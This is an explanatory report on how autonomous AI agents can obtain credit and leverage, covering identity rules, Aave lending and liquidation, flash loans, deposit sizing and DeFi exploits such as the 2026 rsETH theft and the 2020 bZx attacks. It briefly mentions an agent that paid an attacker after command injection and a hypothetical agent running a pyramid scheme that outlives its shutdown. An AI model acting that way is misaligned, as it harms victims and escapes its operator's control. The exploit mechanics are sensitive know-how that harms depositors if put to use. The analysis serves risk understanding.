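# Credit and leverage open to autonomous AI agents

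## What credit is, and what can stand in for an identity check

In finance, an AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out transactions without a human approving each one. The person or company that runs it is its operator. In the past few years, operators have begun to give agents access to money through a crypto wallet or a key that draws on a company's card or account. Marino and Juels (2025) collected some early results in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. An agent called Terminal of Truths promoted a joke token in its wallet until the token was worth over $1 million. Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 but sent $450,000. AIxbt sent $100,000 to an attacker who had injected commands into it.

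Those agents were handling money they already had, but agents can also get credit. Some blockchain programs lend to anyone who locks up assets, some exchanges let a trader hold a position many times larger than the trader's own stake, card companies pay a seller before the buyer pays them, and a few startups lend specifically to agents. A bank that lends to a person starts with an identity check, known as KYC ("know your customer"). An agent has no passport, and the lender may not know that its borrower is software. The lender therefore needs another way to make repayment likely, and its choice largely determines how much an agent can borrow, for how long, and who loses money if the agent doesn't repay.

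### Credit and payment

Credit is the use of someone else's money with an obligation to return it, whereas payment moves money one already has. An agent that spends a cent of its own balance to read a web page has made a payment. If the site instead delivers the page now and bills the agent at the end of the month, the site has given it credit.

Suppose an agent owns $1,000 of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and wants dollars without selling it. The agent locks up the ether as collateral, which the lender may take if the debt goes unpaid, and borrows $600. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan divided by the value of the collateral, here 60%. Say the lender treats anything above 80% as unsafe. If ether loses a quarter of its price, the collateral is worth $750 and the ratio rises to 80%. Any further fall triggers liquidation, the forced sale of collateral to pay down the debt.

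Collateral sometimes loses value faster than the lender can sell it. If the collateral for a $600 debt fetches only $500, the lender can pursue the borrower for the missing $100 if it has recourse, and otherwise absorbs the loss.

If the agent spends the borrowed $600 on more ether, it holds $1,600 of ether on $1,000 of its own money. Its leverage, the size of the position divided by the holder's own money in it, is then 1.6. A 10% fall in the price of ether costs it $160, or 16% of what it started with, and a 10% rise earns it $160 before interest.

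The example also shows why this kind of lender doesn't need to know the borrower's name. A borrower who disappears with the $600 forfeits $1,000 in collateral and so loses $400, as long as the collateral is worth what the lender believes.

### Wallets, contracts and prices

A crypto wallet is software that keeps a private key, a secret number the holder uses to sign transactions. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes this signing power as a bearer asset: whoever has the key controls the money, and nobody can reverse a transaction once it is final. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by fixed rules. Most smart contracts can't be changed afterwards, even by their author, though some developers build in a way to do so. A stablecoin is a token meant to keep the value of a currency, such as USDC for the US dollar, and a company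 usually backs it with reserves.

Smart contracts can't access outside data on their own, so a lending contract needs a service, called an oracle, to supply it with prices. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey edited by Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels, that an oracle can ensure only that data came from a particular source, not that the data is correct. If the price feed overstates the collateral's value, a borrower can take out more than the collateral is worth and never repay.

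A smart contract cannot distinguish a person from a program because both send it the same kind of input, a signed instruction from an address. The contract can verify that the signature matches the address and that the address has the necessary assets. A valid signature proves possession of a key, whether the signer is a person with a phone, a ten-line script or an AI agent.

Gong (2026) writes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that before software can act as a counterparty in conventional finance, someone has to open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks, obtain permissions and settle who is liable. In decentralised finance (DeFi), where financial services run on smart contracts, addresses controlled by software can already trade and borrow. Gong therefore expects agents to do most of their early experimenting there, but adds that this does not make DeFi safer.

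### Where identity checks occur

Someone could usually check a customer's identity at four points between a lending contract and a bank account: the protocol (the smart contracts themselves), the website used to access it, the company that issues the stablecoin, and the exchange that converts crypto into bank money. The rules differ considerably among the four, and in late 2026 several of those rules are still drafts.

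Protocols normally do not check identity. US rules have long concentrated on intermediaries. Allen and colleagues trace this to 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, which separated ordinary users of virtual currency from "exchangers" and "administrators" and counted only the latter two as money transmitters. An operator whose agent holds and spends its own crypto looks like a user under that split. Congress has not replaced the guidance with anything more specific. The Clarity Act would have given the US crypto sector its first regulatory framework, but it failed in the Senate on September 15 (Nam, 2026, *This bill could reshape crypto in America*). The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation of 2023 (MiCA) excludes services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary, but few protocols clearly qualify. The 2021 guidance from the Financial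 Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body whose standards national money-laundering laws follow, similarly exempts software itself but can cover people who control a protocol or have enough influence over it. FATF published a separate report on the problem in July 2026, *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)*.

Most people use a protocol through a website, usually run by a company. The company can block visitors from certain countries or refuse addresses on a sanctions list. An American company running such a site must comply with US sanctions law, like any other American company. Under US and EU rules and the FATF standards, whether the company must also identify its visitors depends broadly on whether it handles customers' assets or acts on their behalf, rather than just displaying what the contracts offer. Any such checks happen on the site,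 while the contract applies its own rules to whatever instruction it receives.

The stablecoin issuer can freeze tokens in somebody else's wallet, which the protocol's developers often cannot do. For now, US law treats issuers as money transmitters. According to FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), this means they do not have to run the full customer identification program that banks run, but they must keep procedures for verifying customers and must collect, and sometimes verify, identifying details for transfers above $3,000. The GENIUS Act, the 2025 stablecoin law, takes effect on January 18, 2027. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, has finished its rules on reserves, redemption and custody for issuers under its authority. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) notes that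 the money-laundering and sanctions rules will come separately.

The drafts of those separate rules treat the primary and secondary markets differently. In the primary market the issuer is a party to the transaction, for example when it sells new tokens or redeems old ones. In the secondary market tokens pass between other people, and the issuer is involved only through its smart contract, as Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) explains. The June 2026 proposal would require issuers to identify only their direct customers. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, reported that the agencies had provisionally rejected a "global" duty to vet everyone who holds the token as unfeasible. Under the April proposal, which FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises, issuers would need the technical means to block, freeze and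 reject unlawful transactions in both markets, though they would not have to report suspicious activity in the secondary one. So when an agent receives USDC from another wallet, the issuer would not know its operator's name but could still freeze the balance. The law firm Troutman (2026) expects the final identification rule in 2027, with compliance 12 months later.

Rules elsewhere are much the same. MiCA lets only banks and licensed e-money institutions issue stablecoins that track a single currency, and both have their own duties to check customers. The FATF standards don't require stablecoin rules beyond those that already cover crypto service providers, according to CMS's *FATF* (2026). But FATF's *Targeted report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) warned in March about criminals who pass stablecoins directly between wallets that no company manages. JD Supra's *FATF Targeted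 Report On Stablecoins And Unhosted Wallets* lists the report's good practices, which include the ability to freeze or destroy tokens after issue, customer checks at redemption and, where appropriate, lists of approved or blocked addresses inside the token contract.

Exchanges face the strictest duties. In the US they are money transmitters, with the same $3,000 threshold for transfers. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN has dropped a plan to lower the threshold for cross-border transactions and apply it to crypto. EU exchanges must pass on information about the sender and recipient with crypto transfers of any amount, and another regulation bans anonymous accounts from July 2027. FATF asks countries to license or register exchanges and make them check their customers.

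The exchange learns the name of whoever cashes out, but this may happen months after the loan, which is a problem for the lender. Marino and Juels add that the spread of stablecoins may reduce the need to use an exchange at all, since a growing number of sellers accept them directly.

### What a lender can use instead

Lenders that do not identify the borrower, or cannot, have a handful of substitutes:

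- Collateral, as in the ether example. The borrower leaves behind more than it takes.
- Repayment within one transaction. A blockchain carries out a transaction completely or not at all, so a contract can lend on the condition that the same transaction returns the money. If it does not, the loan never happened.
- Margin with forced closing. A trader puts up a small sum against a large position, and the exchange closes the position when losses have eaten most of that sum.
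- Reputation. The lender looks at the record of an address or a registered agent and expects the borrower to value future loans more than the money in hand.
- An identified operator who owes the debt. The agent spends, and a person or company with a name receives the bill.

Collateral, margin and single-transaction repayment protect the lender equally well whether the borrower is honest or a thief, provided that the prices and the code are right. Margin and single-transaction repayment also restrict how the borrower can use the money. A margin borrower holds a position on the exchange and usually cannot withdraw the borrowed sum, and a single-transaction borrower has to return it before the transaction ends. A borrower who has posted collateral can spend the loan on anything, as the agent with the ether did, because the lender already holds something worth more. Reputation gives the lender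 nothing to seize, and it is fragile where new addresses are free, because a defaulter can abandon the old address and its bad record. A debt in the operator's name avoids that weakness because the lender can check the operator's identity instead of the agent's. Gong treats this as the normal legal position, in which the agent acts for a principal that is still a human or an institution.

### Whether a wallet makes an agent harder to stop

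Recourse against an operator requires that someone can find the operator and, if necessary, halt the agent. Marino and Juels doubt that this will always be possible. They think access to crypto creates new ways for AI to do harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Autonomy means that no bank can stop or reverse what the agent does. Anonymity means that investigators may be unable to connect an address to an agent, or even to notice that an agent is at work. Automaticity means that a smart contract can pay strangers when fixed conditions are met, so they will work for an agent without having to trust it. In their running example, an agent told to grow its holdings however it sees fit launches a pyramid scheme. The contract could go on collecting from victims after someone has switched the agent off. Marino and Juels would even class access to crypto as a dangerous capability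 in itself, because it is so close to the ability to acquire resources of any kind.

Allen and colleagues respond to a related claim, common among companies that sell wallets for agents, that a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and "survive" on its own. They separate two meanings of autonomy. An AI system has intelligence autonomy if it acts on what it perceives and learns, and execution autonomy if others cannot tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides automation rather than either kind of autonomy. The agent can transact without a human approving each step, which ordinary payment systems can also allow, but it still runs on servers that an administrator can shut down.

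The two positions are closer than they look, and Juels is an author of both papers. Allen and colleagues are right about the ordinary case, where an agent runs on rented servers and its operator wants to keep control. Marino and Juels worry about operators who do not want control, and about projects that run agents on decentralised networks of protected hardware, where there may be no single machine to turn off. The survey also lists unstoppable agents among the dangers of combining the two technologies, and Marino and Juels concede that exchanges, stablecoin freezes and the public record of transactions weaken their case. For a lender, though, the off switch helps less than the survey's argument might suggest. Shutting down a server prevents further transactions, but it does not recover money already sent or repay a loan.

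### Deposits and the largest gain

If nobody can count on reversing a transfer or suing the borrower, one remaining safeguard is to make the agent put up a deposit beforehand, also called a bond, which it forfeits if it breaks its commitments. The required size depends on the most the agent could gain by breaking them.

Call the gain G, the deposit D and the probability of getting caught p. An agent that cheats takes G and loses D with probability p, so on average it comes out ahead by G − pD. Cheating does not pay on average when

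pD ≥ G, or equivalently D ≥ G/p.

Suppose an agent buys supplies for a customer and could divert at most $10,000. If audits catch only half of all diversions, the customer needs a deposit of $20,000. With a deposit of $10,000, an agent that diverted the full amount would expect to forfeit $5,000 and come out $5,000 ahead. Better audits reduce the deposit needed, to a little over $11,100 if they catch 90% of diversions.

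The formula applies when a cheat keeps the gain even if caught. If a court or bank can recover the money, the condition weakens to pD ≥ (1 − p)G, and a $10,000 deposit would be enough at even odds of being caught. On a blockchain, the stricter original formula is the prudent choice.

Using a deposit as a deterrent also assumes that whoever could lose it weighs expected losses. No deposit would have deterred Lobstar Wilde, because it made a mistake. A deposit could only have compensated whoever lost money, up to the amount deposited. Since the operator normally funds the deposit, much of its effect may come from giving the operator a reason to supervise the agent. An operator with a known name and assets that a court can reach already has some reason to do so, so a customer might accept a smaller deposit from one.

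G, the agent's gain from cheating, is the hard number to estimate. Whoever demands the deposit has to set it in advance, while the agent can wait until cheating is most profitable, so G has to be the largest gain available rather than the average. At any given p, estimating G at half its true value produces half the deposit required. The obvious estimate, whatever the agent's wallet and mandate let it access, leaves out anything the agent could borrow.

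## Aave: loans against collateral from a shared pool

Aave is the largest lending pool on public blockchains, and any address that posts acceptable collateral can borrow from its open markets. On November 10, 2026, those markets held $16.36 billion in assets and had $11.89 billion out on loan, according to EconoTimes' *Aave's Lending Markets Hold $16.36 Billion in TVL* (2026). Holders of the AAVE token, collectively called the Aave DAO, set the rules by vote and leave faster decisions to risk managers such as the firm LlamaRisk.

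The current version, V4, opened on Ethereum on March 30, 2026. Most of the money is still in V3, since V4's deposits passed $2 billion only in November, according to EconoTimes' *Aave V4 Deposits Pass $2 Billion* (2026). V3 runs a separate pool for each market, while V4 gathers deposits into shared "hubs". Each V4 "spoke" has its own collateral rules and draws on a hub up to a credit limit. Aave Labs' *Aave V4 is Live on Ethereum* describes the caps at launch as deliberately conservative. For a borrower, the two versions work much the same way until liquidation.

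### One loan, from deposit to liquidation

Suppose an agent has $10,000 of ether and wants dollars. It deposits the ether into a pool that others borrow from. The deposit earns interest and counts as collateral. If the maximum loan-to-value ratio is 80%, the agent can borrow up to $8,000 of USDC that other people have deposited. The loan has no due date, and the debt grows with interest until the agent repays it or someone liquidates the position.

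The interest rate depends on utilisation, the share of a pool's money that is out on loan. Call it U. Up to an optimal level U* the rate rises gently, and above that level it rises steeply. With a base rate of zero,

rate = r₁ × U/U* when U is at or below U*, and
rate = r₁ + r₂ × (U − U*)/(1 − U*) when U is above it.

CoinLab's *Aave lifts WETH borrow cap to 1.95M, reopening ether loans* (2026) gives figures for Aave's main pool of WETH (ether in the token format that lending contracts accept). They fit this curve with U* = 92%, r₁ = 2.1% and r₂ of about 10%. At 90% utilisation, a borrower pays about 2.06% a year. On December 5, 99.3% of the pool was lent and the rate reached 11.18%, close to the 11.2% the formula gives. A high rate pushes borrowers to repay and attracts new deposits, which is meant to keep some of the pool unlent. V4 adds a surcharge for borrowers with weaker collateral.

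Aave tracks the safety of each position with a health factor. Otomato, a software vendor, gives the V3 formula, which for a single kind of collateral is

health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold / debt.

The liquidation threshold is a little higher than the borrowing limit. With a threshold of 82.5%, the agent that borrowed the full $8,000 has a health factor of 10,000 × 0.825 / 8,000, or about 1.03. Anyone may liquidate the position if its health factor falls below 1. Even if the price of ether never moved, interest of 5% a year on the debt would bring the health factor down to 1 in about seven months, ignoring what the ether earns. Limits of 80% and 82.5% are close to those V3 has long used for ether, though *DeFi Lending Reprices Risk as Liquidations Return* (Thompson, 2026) reported a September proposal to recalibrate them.

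If ether then falls by 4%, the collateral is worth $9,600 and the health factor is 0.99. A liquidator, usually a bot, repays part of the debt and takes collateral worth that amount plus a bonus, say 5%. In V3 the liquidator can normally repay half the debt, or all of it once the health factor is below 0.95. Here it repays $4,000 and takes $4,200 of ether, so the liquidation costs the agent $200.

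V4 replaces V3's fixed half with a target health factor. Aave Labs' *Aave V4's New Liquidation Engine* explains that the liquidator normally repays only enough to reach the target set for that spoke, and that the bonus grows as the position gets worse. With a target of 1.05 and the same 5% bonus, the liquidator would repay about $2,610 and the agent would lose about $130. A higher target allows a larger repayment. At 1.24 the liquidator could repay about $5,350, more than under V3, so Aave Labs' claim that V4 ends excessive liquidation holds only if the target is low enough. Small borrowers gain less from the change. According to Aave's V4 documentation, the liquidator must clear the whole position if a partial liquidation would leave less than $1,000 of debt or collateral, so an agent that had started with $1,000 of ether would have its entire loan closed.

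With these numbers, the collateral covers both the debt and the liquidator's bonus only until ether has fallen about another 13% from the price at which liquidation became possible. Below that, part of the debt is unbacked. Aave has no recourse against an anonymous address, so the people who deposited the borrowed asset bear the shortfall, called bad debt, unless a reserve or donor covers it.

Crypto prices can fall that far quickly. In the crash of December 4–5, 2026, bitcoin fell to $43,303 from $61,243 four days earlier, as Berkowitz reported in *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (2026). Ether lost 12.7% in 24 hours. EconoTimes' *Three Positions on Aave Liquidated, Involving 31,636 Ether (ETH)* (2026) reported that three positions holding about $44.7 million of ether were liquidated within two hours, while three others, holding about $297 million, were 1.5% to 2.1% away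 from liquidation.

### Leverage by repeated borrowing

An agent that wants more exposure to ether, rather than dollars, can use the loan to buy ether, deposit that too, and borrow again. Let E be its own money and k the loan-to-value ratio it borrows at. The deposits are E, then kE, then k²E, and so on, each smaller than the last. If the agent keeps going, its collateral approaches

E + kE + k²E + … = E/(1 − k),

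and its debt approaches the same sum without the first term, kE/(1 − k). With E = $1,000 and k = 0.8, that is $5,000 of collateral and $4,000 of debt, or leverage of 5. Ten rounds of borrowing bring the collateral to about $4,570, and a flash loan can replace the rounds with a single transaction.

The finished position has very little room for error. Liquidation becomes possible when the price has fallen by

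1 − k/threshold = 1 − 0.8/0.825,

which is about 3%. At that point the $5,000 of ether is worth about $4,850, and the agent has lost 15% of its own money before any bonus. A single loan taken to the same 80% limit would become liquidatable after the same 3% fall, but the borrower would have only $1,000 of ether exposed to it.

Borrowers can get much higher leverage when their collateral tracks the price of the asset they borrow. The main example is staked-ether tokens, which represent ether locked up to earn rewards on Ethereum. One of them, rsETH, had a borrowing limit of 93% and a liquidation threshold of 95%, according to Greenfield, in *[TEMP CHECK] Post-rsETH Collateral Framework*. Repeated borrowing at 93% approaches a leverage of 14, and a fall of about 2% against ether is then enough to trigger liquidation. Borrowers do use these limits. On November 9, 2026, $279.4 million of another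 such token, osETH, backed $256.6 million of WETH debt, according to EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026). The borrowers' own stake was the $22.8 million difference, so their leverage was about 12.

At that leverage, a small pricing error can do as much damage as a market fall. A fault in Aave's price system once undervalued wstETH, a widely held staked-ether token, and set off $26 million of liquidations across 34 accounts. According to Value the Markets' *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*, liquidators made nearly 499 ether and Aave had no bad debt, so the borrowers bore the cost.

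### Why walking away normally loses money

As with any overcollateralised loan, an agent that abandons its Aave debt forfeits more than it keeps, in this case $10,000 of ether for $8,000. It does slightly better if it waits for the liquidation and withdraws the remaining collateral, but it still loses the liquidation bonus. An agent that has borrowed repeatedly has no borrowed money to keep, because it has put that money back into the pool as collateral. With an 80% borrowing limit, the protection fails once the collateral is actually worth less than 80% of the price the pool uses.

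An agent with $10,000 of ether could raise the full amount by selling it, but only $8,000 by borrowing against it on Aave. Borrowing lets the agent keep its exposure to ether while it spends, and it can multiply that exposure by repeatedly borrowing to buy more ether. This kind of credit therefore matters most to estimates of the agent's largest gain when the agent could profit from a price movement that it can cause or foresee.

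### Language models in a simulated lending market

An AI agent with access to this leverage may not use it sensibly. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (Li, 2026) tested whether a detail as trivial as the order of options in a menu changes how much language models borrow.

Each simulated market had 15 borrowers, five each running Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which are small models that anyone can download. Their instructions ranged from opportunistic to protective of capital. Each borrower started with 5 to 15 collateral tokens, priced at $100 each, and a debt equal to 25% to 55% of the collateral's value. In each of 15 rounds, a borrower could "lever up" (borrow USDC, buy one to five more tokens and post them as collateral), "delever" (sell collateral and repay) or hold. The rules resembled Aave's. Borrowers could borrow up to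 70% of their collateral's value and faced liquidation if their debt rose above 80%, with an 8% bonus for the liquidator.

Li ran 12 pairs of markets, and both markets in each pair began with identical balances and news. In one, all 15 borrowers saw the three options in the same order. In the other, Li spread the six possible orders among the borrowers.

The listing order affected how much debt the markets ended with. All four markets that listed "lever up" first ended with more debt than their partners, which listed "delever" first. Their average debt was $11,435, 58% more than the $7,218 average for their partners. The main test, which Li had fixed in advance, gave a p-value of 2/8,100, the lowest the design allowed.

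The borrowing limit only partly reduced this effect. It blocked 250 of the 886 requests to borrow and cut back another 48, whereas 230 of the 235 requests to sell collateral went through. When Li replayed the recorded requests under different rules, 41% of the difference in borrowing remained, compared with 93% of the difference in repayment. More of the repayment difference remained because, as on Aave, a limit can stop a borrower from adding debt, but no rule makes a borrower reduce debt before liquidation.

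Nobody in the experiment was liquidated, and the lender lost nothing. Li calculated what a sudden 30% price fall would have done to the final balances. The lender would have written off $630 per market where "lever up" came first and $151 where "delever" came first. Losses rose faster than debt because they come only from borrowers whose loan-to-value ratio was above about 65% before the fall, and extra debt pushed more borrowers over that threshold.

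These results come from weak models in a very thin market. Buying five tokens raised the price by about 1%, and the borrowing limit used the new price, so one borrower's purchase let the others borrow more. Aave takes its prices from outside oracles, which makes this feedback much weaker. Llama bought 86% of the tokens purchased on credit, and Qwen never traded. Larger models, including Gemini 4 Argon, mostly declined to trade in fixed test situations without news. They did trade in a market with price-relevant news, where the menu order still shifted their debt about a quarter as much as it shifted the small models' debt.

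Outside the experiment, many agents running on the same interface can probably also take on debt together for no economic reason, which leaves a pool more exposed when prices fall. The experiment provides no evidence on default, because none of its three options let a borrower take the loan out of the market.

### The rsETH loss of April 2026

On April 18, 2026, Aave accepted bad collateral from an attacker in the form of rsETH, a token issued by a project called Kelp. A bridge held rsETH on Ethereum while copies circulated on other blockchains, and the two amounts were supposed to match. Aave service providers' *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) describes how the bridge, which relied on a single verifier, accepted a forged message and released 116,500 rsETH to the attacker.

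Delphi Digital points out that so many tokens would have been hard to sell in a thin market. The attacker instead deposited 89,567 of them in Aave, where the price feed valued them at $221 million, and borrowed about $193 million, nearly all of it in WETH. Default is normally a bad deal for the borrower, but the attacker had paid nothing for the collateral. The bridge was left with enough rsETH to back only about 26% of the copies on other chains, but Aave's feed still quoted the old price.

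The service providers' report stresses that Aave's contracts worked as designed and that the failure began elsewhere. Greenfield, a member of Aave's forum, called it a failure of collateral listing, since Aave had granted a 93% limit to a token wrapped in several layers of third-party software. Both accounts are factually correct, but Greenfield's is more useful to a lender because the contracts could only apply the limits that Aave's voters and risk managers had chosen. Nine days before the attack, LlamaRisk's *Risk Stewards* (2026) had recommended raising the maximum amount of rsETH that Aave would accept on Ethereum from 480,000 to 530,000 tokens, largely because of demand from leveraged borrowers. The attacker later deposited 53,400 rsETH there.

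Aave's guardians, who can act without a vote, began freezing rsETH about 85 minutes after the theft, but the loans had already been made. The service providers estimated bad debt of $123.7 million if every rsETH holder shared the loss, and $230.1 million if it fell only on holders of the copies. Depositors rushed to withdraw, and within hours the WETH pool and the main stablecoin pools had lent out everything they had, so the remaining depositors could not withdraw.

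An empty pool also makes liquidation harder. A liquidator who seizes WETH collateral expects to receive WETH, but the pool had none and could offer only a claim on future repayments. Risk managers cut the interest rate on WETH loans to keep borrowing costs sustainable, even though the rate curve is meant to raise rates in a shortage.

Closing the attacker's loans took human intervention. Their health factors were still above 1 at the quoted price, so no one could liquidate them. In May, Aave's voters approved a change to the price feed that made the loans eligible for liquidation, and The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026) reports that the seized collateral went to a recovery fund. Donations also helped cover the shortfall. OAK Research lists 25,000 ether committed from Aave's treasury and 5,000 offered by EtherFi, another staking project. Much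 of the cost moved from depositors to Aave and to projects that wanted to contain the damage, though no contract obliged them to pay.

### Caps, available cash and closed pools

Aave limits the damage from any one asset with a supply cap, the most of a token it will accept, and a borrow cap, the most it will lend. A supply cap limits a theft like the one in April because an attacker can deposit bad tokens only until the cap is reached. Zippfeed counts roughly 295 changes to V3's settings after the theft, including cuts to 168 supply caps and 66 borrow caps. According to Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi Protocol Aave Updates Collateral Evaluation Processes Following rsETH Bridge Exploit* (2026), Aave also drew up stricter listing requirements that explicitly address bridges, and began exploring automatic controls that would set an asset's loan-to-value ratio to zero when warning signs appear. In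 November, LlamaRisk proposed freezing osETH and two other collateral tokens.

Caps can also suddenly stop honest borrowers from taking new loans. After the December crash, Aave cut the borrow cap on its main WETH pool from 2.05 million to 1.5 million WETH. Borrowers already owed more than that, so new loans stopped. CoinLab reports that only about 14,400 WETH remained unlent at the time. On December 7, Aave raised the cap to 1.95 million WETH, which allowed about 92,000 WETH of new loans. The interest rate would start to climb steeply after the first 38,400 WETH, worth about $55 million.

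An agent can borrow up to the smallest of three amounts: what its collateral allows, what remains under the borrow cap, and what the pool has left to lend. For an agent with a few thousand dollars, its own collateral will almost always be the tightest limit, unless the operator lets it borrow against the operator's deposit. The other two limits matter for an attacker with hundreds of millions in dubious tokens, or for anyone who needs a loan during a crash.

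Some pools do require an identity check. On Horizon, Aave's market for loans against tokenised securities, anyone can supply stablecoins, but only investors approved by a security's issuer can post that security as collateral. An agent can borrow there only through an operator who has passed the issuer's checks.

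## Flash loans: credit that must be repaid in the same transaction

Unlike an ordinary Aave loan, a flash loan requires no collateral. An agent that can afford the transaction fee can borrow hundreds of millions of dollars, as long as it returns the money before the transaction ends. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) credits a project called Marble with the idea. Aave began advertising flash loans widely in January 2020, and two well-known attacks followed within weeks.

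### Why the lender needs neither collateral nor a name

A blockchain transaction can contain many steps, such as moving money from a lender to a borrower, trading it on two exchanges and sending it back. The network carries out the steps in order but records the results only if the whole transaction succeeds. If it fails, every balance stays as it was before. Computer scientists call this all-or-nothing property atomicity.

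A flash lender's contract sends out the money, lets the borrower's code run, and then tries to collect the loan plus any fee. If it can't collect the full amount, it cancels the transaction, which undoes the loan and everything the borrower did with it. A thief who forwards the borrowed money to another wallet gains nothing, because the cancellation undoes that transfer too. The lender can therefore ignore who the borrower is, what it owns and whether it has defaulted before.

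Qin and colleagues note that the lender's one remaining risk is a flaw in its own contract or in the blockchain. When a flash loan finances a theft, the loss normally falls on the users of another contract. The borrower risks only the transaction fee, which the network keeps even if the transaction fails. That fee can be substantial, since flash loans tend to be complicated transactions. *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi* (Saggers, Alemu and Mnohoghitnei, 2023) examined 60,000 flash loans on Aave and found that they cost about 15 times as much as a standard transaction.

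### Fees and the size of the loan

To take a $1 million flash loan from Aave, an agent needs its own small smart contract to receive the money. Aave's pool transfers $1 million of USDC to that contract, the contract uses it, and the pool takes back $1,000,500. The extra $500 is a 0.05% fee, the rate Aave gives for a new V3 market. Aave's voters can change the rate, and approved borrowers can be exempt. The loan carries no interest because no time passes before it is repaid.

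Other lenders charge less. The lending protocol Morpho charges no fee, according to its *Flash Loans*. It keeps the money of all its markets in one contract, so a flash borrower can use all of it at once. Sky, formerly MakerDAO, creates new units of its stablecoin Dai for the borrower and destroys them on repayment. MakerDAO's *Executive Vote* set the initial ceiling at 500 million Dai and the fee at 0.05%. Spark lists the same ceiling but a current fee of zero. On the exchange Uniswap, a borrower pays only the normal trading fee, according to guotie's *AAVE Source Code Analysis*.

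Aave and Morpho can lend only what is left in their pools at that moment, while Sky's ceiling doesn't depend on deposits. When Aave's main WETH pool ran low after the December 2026 crash, the largest possible flash loan from it was roughly $20 million. A borrower who needs more than one pool has available can combine loans from several lenders in one transaction.

An agent can also use a flash loan to set up an ordinary loan. To reach the $5,000 position in the earlier Aave example without repeated borrowing, the agent could take a flash loan of $4,000, buy the extra ether, deposit all $5,000 of ether as collateral, and repay the flash loan with an ordinary loan of $4,000. The leverage remains after the transaction, until the agent repays the ordinary loan or someone liquidates the position. Liquidators also use flash loans, to repay a borrower's debt without holding the money themselves.

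### A lawful arbitrage

Saggers and colleagues describe arbitrage, buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, as the most common use of flash loans. Many blockchain exchanges hold two assets in a pool and set the price by the constant-product rule, which keeps the product of the two amounts the same through every trade. Buying ether from a pool of ether and dollars adds dollars and removes ether, so each further unit of ether costs more.

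Suppose pool A holds 1,000 ETH and $2,000,000, so its price is $2,000 per ETH, and pool B holds 1,000 ETH and $2,100,000, so its price is $2,100. Neither charges a trading fee. A trader with $1,000 buys just under 0.5 ETH from A and sells it to B for about $1,049, a gain of $49.

For any sum x, the trader gets 1,000x/(2,000,000 + x) ETH from pool A. Selling that ether to pool B gives

gain = 2,100,000x/(2,000,000 + 2x) − x.

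| Dollars put in | Gain before the loan fee |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | $49 |
| $10,000 | $396 |
| $24,700 | $610 |
| $40,000 | $385 |
| $50,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 | −$4,545 |

The most profitable loan is about $24,700. It buys 12.2 ETH, and after the trade the price in both pools is about $2,050. Beyond that point, any more ether would cost more in one pool than it would sell for in the other. A trader with no money who borrowed $100,000 and put all of it into the trade could not repay, so the transaction would fail. Aave's fee on the most profitable loan would be about $12. A 0.3% trading fee in each pool, the rate Qin and colleagues give for Uniswap, would reduce the gain by more, to about $470 at best.

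Credit raises this trader's gain from $49 to $610 and then stops helping, however much more the lender offers. The ceiling comes from the pools. If both pools hold the same amount of ether, R is the number of dollars in the cheaper one and g is the price gap as a fraction, the best gain is

R(√(1 + g) − 1)²/2,

or roughly Rg²/8 when the gap is small. Pools ten times as deep would allow ten times the gain, and a gap twice as wide would allow about four times.

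Actual trades can be much larger. On July 31, 2020, a trader borrowed 2.048 million USDC, exchanged it for Dai in one pool and back into USDC in another, and made $16,182. Qin and colleagues consider this kind of arbitrage generally harmless and attribute it to having many exchanges that don't coordinate their prices.

### The two attacks of February 2020

An attacker uses a flash loan to create a price gap at someone else's expense, whereas an arbitrageur trades on one that already exists. Qin and colleagues reconstructed two early attacks in which lenders on bZx, a platform for leveraged trading, lost money.

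On February 15, 2020, an attacker took out a flash loan of 10,000 ETH. The attacker deposited 5,500 ETH in the lending pool Compound and borrowed 112 WBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin. The attacker then gave bZx 1,300 ETH as margin for a leveraged bet on bitcoin against ether. To open the position, bZx added about 4,338 ETH of its lenders' money and bought WBTC from a Uniswap pool that was far too small for the order, paying about three times the market price. The attacker sold the 112 borrowed WBTC into the same pool at the inflated price, received 6,871 ETH and repaid the flash loan.

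This left only 71 ETH of immediate profit. Most of the gain came over the next two days, as the attacker bought back 112 WBTC at ordinary prices, repaid Compound and recovered the 5,500 ETH. The attacker's total profit was 1,194 ETH, or about $350,000. The lenders on bZx lost about 2,331 ETH, nearly twice as much, so a deposit just large enough to deter the attacker would not have covered their losses. The bZx contracts contained a check that should have stopped the trade, but the code did not call it properly.

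The second attack, on February 18, exploited a price feed. The attacker borrowed 7,500 ETH and spent 900 of them on sUSD, a dollar stablecoin, in two thinly traded markets that bZx used to value the token. This raised sUSD's quoted price to about two and a half times its earlier level. The attacker bought more sUSD elsewhere at the normal price, posted all of the sUSD as collateral on bZx and borrowed 6,799 ETH. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker kept 2,381 ETH, or about $635,000, and abandoned the collateral. The rsETH thief did much the same on Aave in 2026, with a token that the price feed overvalued for a different reason.

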